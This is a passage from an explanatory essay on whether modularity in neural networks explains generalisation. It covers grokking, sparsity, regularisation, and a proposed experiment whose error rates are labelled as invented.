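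More evidence comes from grokking, in which a network first fits its training examples without generalising and then, after much more training, suddenly generalises. Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, studied grokking in networks with 1,000 hidden neurons. The inputs were lists of 40 numbers, each either −1 or 1. The correct answer was always the product of the numbers in the same three positions, which the network had to discover from 1,000 examples.

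At intervals during training, Merrill and colleagues removed as many of the neurons with the smallest incoming weights as they could without changing any prediction. The number of neurons left fell by orders of magnitude at about the time the network began to generalise. Just before this change, the weights into the surviving neurons grew rapidly, while those into most of the others shrank. Three runs ended with six neurons and the other two with eight. Eight are enough to have one neuron for each of the 2³ combinations of three inputs, and Merrill and colleagues also found a way to do the task with six. A solution with four exists, but none of the networks learned it.

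This is good evidence that generalisation and sparsity can arrive together, but a sparse network isn't necessarily modular. The final network has one small circuit that computes one function, and Merrill and colleagues did not test whether it divides further. A participant in the forum discussion *Grokking, memorization, and generalization* calls the sparsity explanation useful but doubts that it covers many of the interesting cases. Song and Ye explain grokking on modular arithmetic in a way that does not depend on modules. In *Model Capacity Determines Grokking through Competing Memorisation and Generalisation Speeds*, they attribute it to how fast a network of a given size memorises and how fast it generalises.

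A low n-cut does not by itself show that a network will do well on new data. Filan and colleagues found that networks that had memorised random labels, and so had learned nothing that could generalise, were about as clusterable as networks trained on real digits.

### Does regularisation work through modularity?

Regularisation methods such as dropout and weight penalties often improve performance on new data. *Regularization Causes Modularity Causes Generalization*, a forum post labelled exploratory, proposes that they do so by making networks modular. It combines findings that regularisation and pruning increase modularity with findings that modular networks adapt faster when the goal changes. The post treats this adaptability as a form of generalisation.

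The evidence for the first step is mixed. The post cites Filan and colleagues for the effect of L1 and L2 penalties, but in their fully connected networks both penalties usually left the trained network less clusterable than shuffled copies of itself. Dropout did increase clustering in those networks. The post attributes this to redundancy, arguing that a network whose neurons fail at random needs parts that can stand in for each other, and that a redundant system has to be modular.

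But redundancy doesn't require modules. Suppose a network carries two signals, a and b, with 50 neurons that each hold a + b and 50 that each hold a − b. Losing any one neuron hardly affects either signal, even though every neuron carries information about both. The post's author also concedes, in a reply to a commenter, that neurons could become more robust to dropout by forming more connections, which would work against modularity.

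The second step changes the meaning of generalisation. In Clune and colleagues' simulations, modular networks adapted faster to a new goal, but they kept evolving after the goal changed. An image classifier has to handle new images without further training. A network could be good at one of these tasks and not the other.

Regularisation could at least as plausibly improve generalisation directly and produce modularity as a side effect. In Wilson's polynomial example, a penalty on the higher-order terms improves predictions even though the polynomial has no modules. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* proposes that a generalising circuit produces stronger outputs than a memorising one with the same total weight size. A penalty on weights would then favour the generalising circuit, whether or not it was modular. Simplicity could also cause both, if solutions with low learning coefficients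 tend to generalise and to be modular.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

All of these explanations predict that regularised networks will be more modular and generalise better, so another correlation between modularity and generalisation would not show which explanation is right. To find out, researchers would have to vary modularity and regularisation independently. The table uses invented error rates on new data to show what each explanation predicts if it alone is correct.

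| Network | Regularisation works through modularity | Regularisation works directly |
|---|---|---|
| No regularisation, not modular | 10% | 10% |
| No regularisation, made modular | 5% | 10% |
| Regularised, kept from becoming modular | 10% | 5% |
| Regularised and modular | 5% | 5% |

If both explanations are partly right, the two middle rows would fall between these extremes.

Researchers should compare modular and non-modular networks that fit the training data equally well. Removing the connections between modules also makes a network smaller, so the comparison network should lose the same number of connections at random. Ablations should confirm that the modules work separately, because rescaling neurons can change the n-cut without changing what a network does. The tests should include both new examples and new combinations of familiar parts.

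Filan and colleagues have already run part of this experiment. Starting from modular weights made their digit-recognition networks much more clusterable but hardly changed their accuracy. This counts against the idea that any increase in modularity helps. But recognising digits is an easy task with little room for improvement, and the neurons were grouped at random, so there was no reason to expect the groups to match the parts of the task.

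*Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* reports a benefit when the modules match the function being learned. It compared three architectures on functions that process two inputs separately before combining them, and the network with a separate module for each input generalised far outside the range of its training data. All three used the same weight decay, so the architecture must account for the difference in generalisation. But the researchers chose the modules to fit the functions, so the result does not show that modules formed by regularisation would help in the same way.

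The third row of the table is the hardest to test, because testing it requires regularised networks that stay mixed. On a task with known parts, researchers could reverse the clusterability reward of Golechha and colleagues, so that training favours connections between the parts. They could also use tasks with no separable parts. If regularisation helped just as much on those tasks, its usual benefit could hardly depend on modularity.
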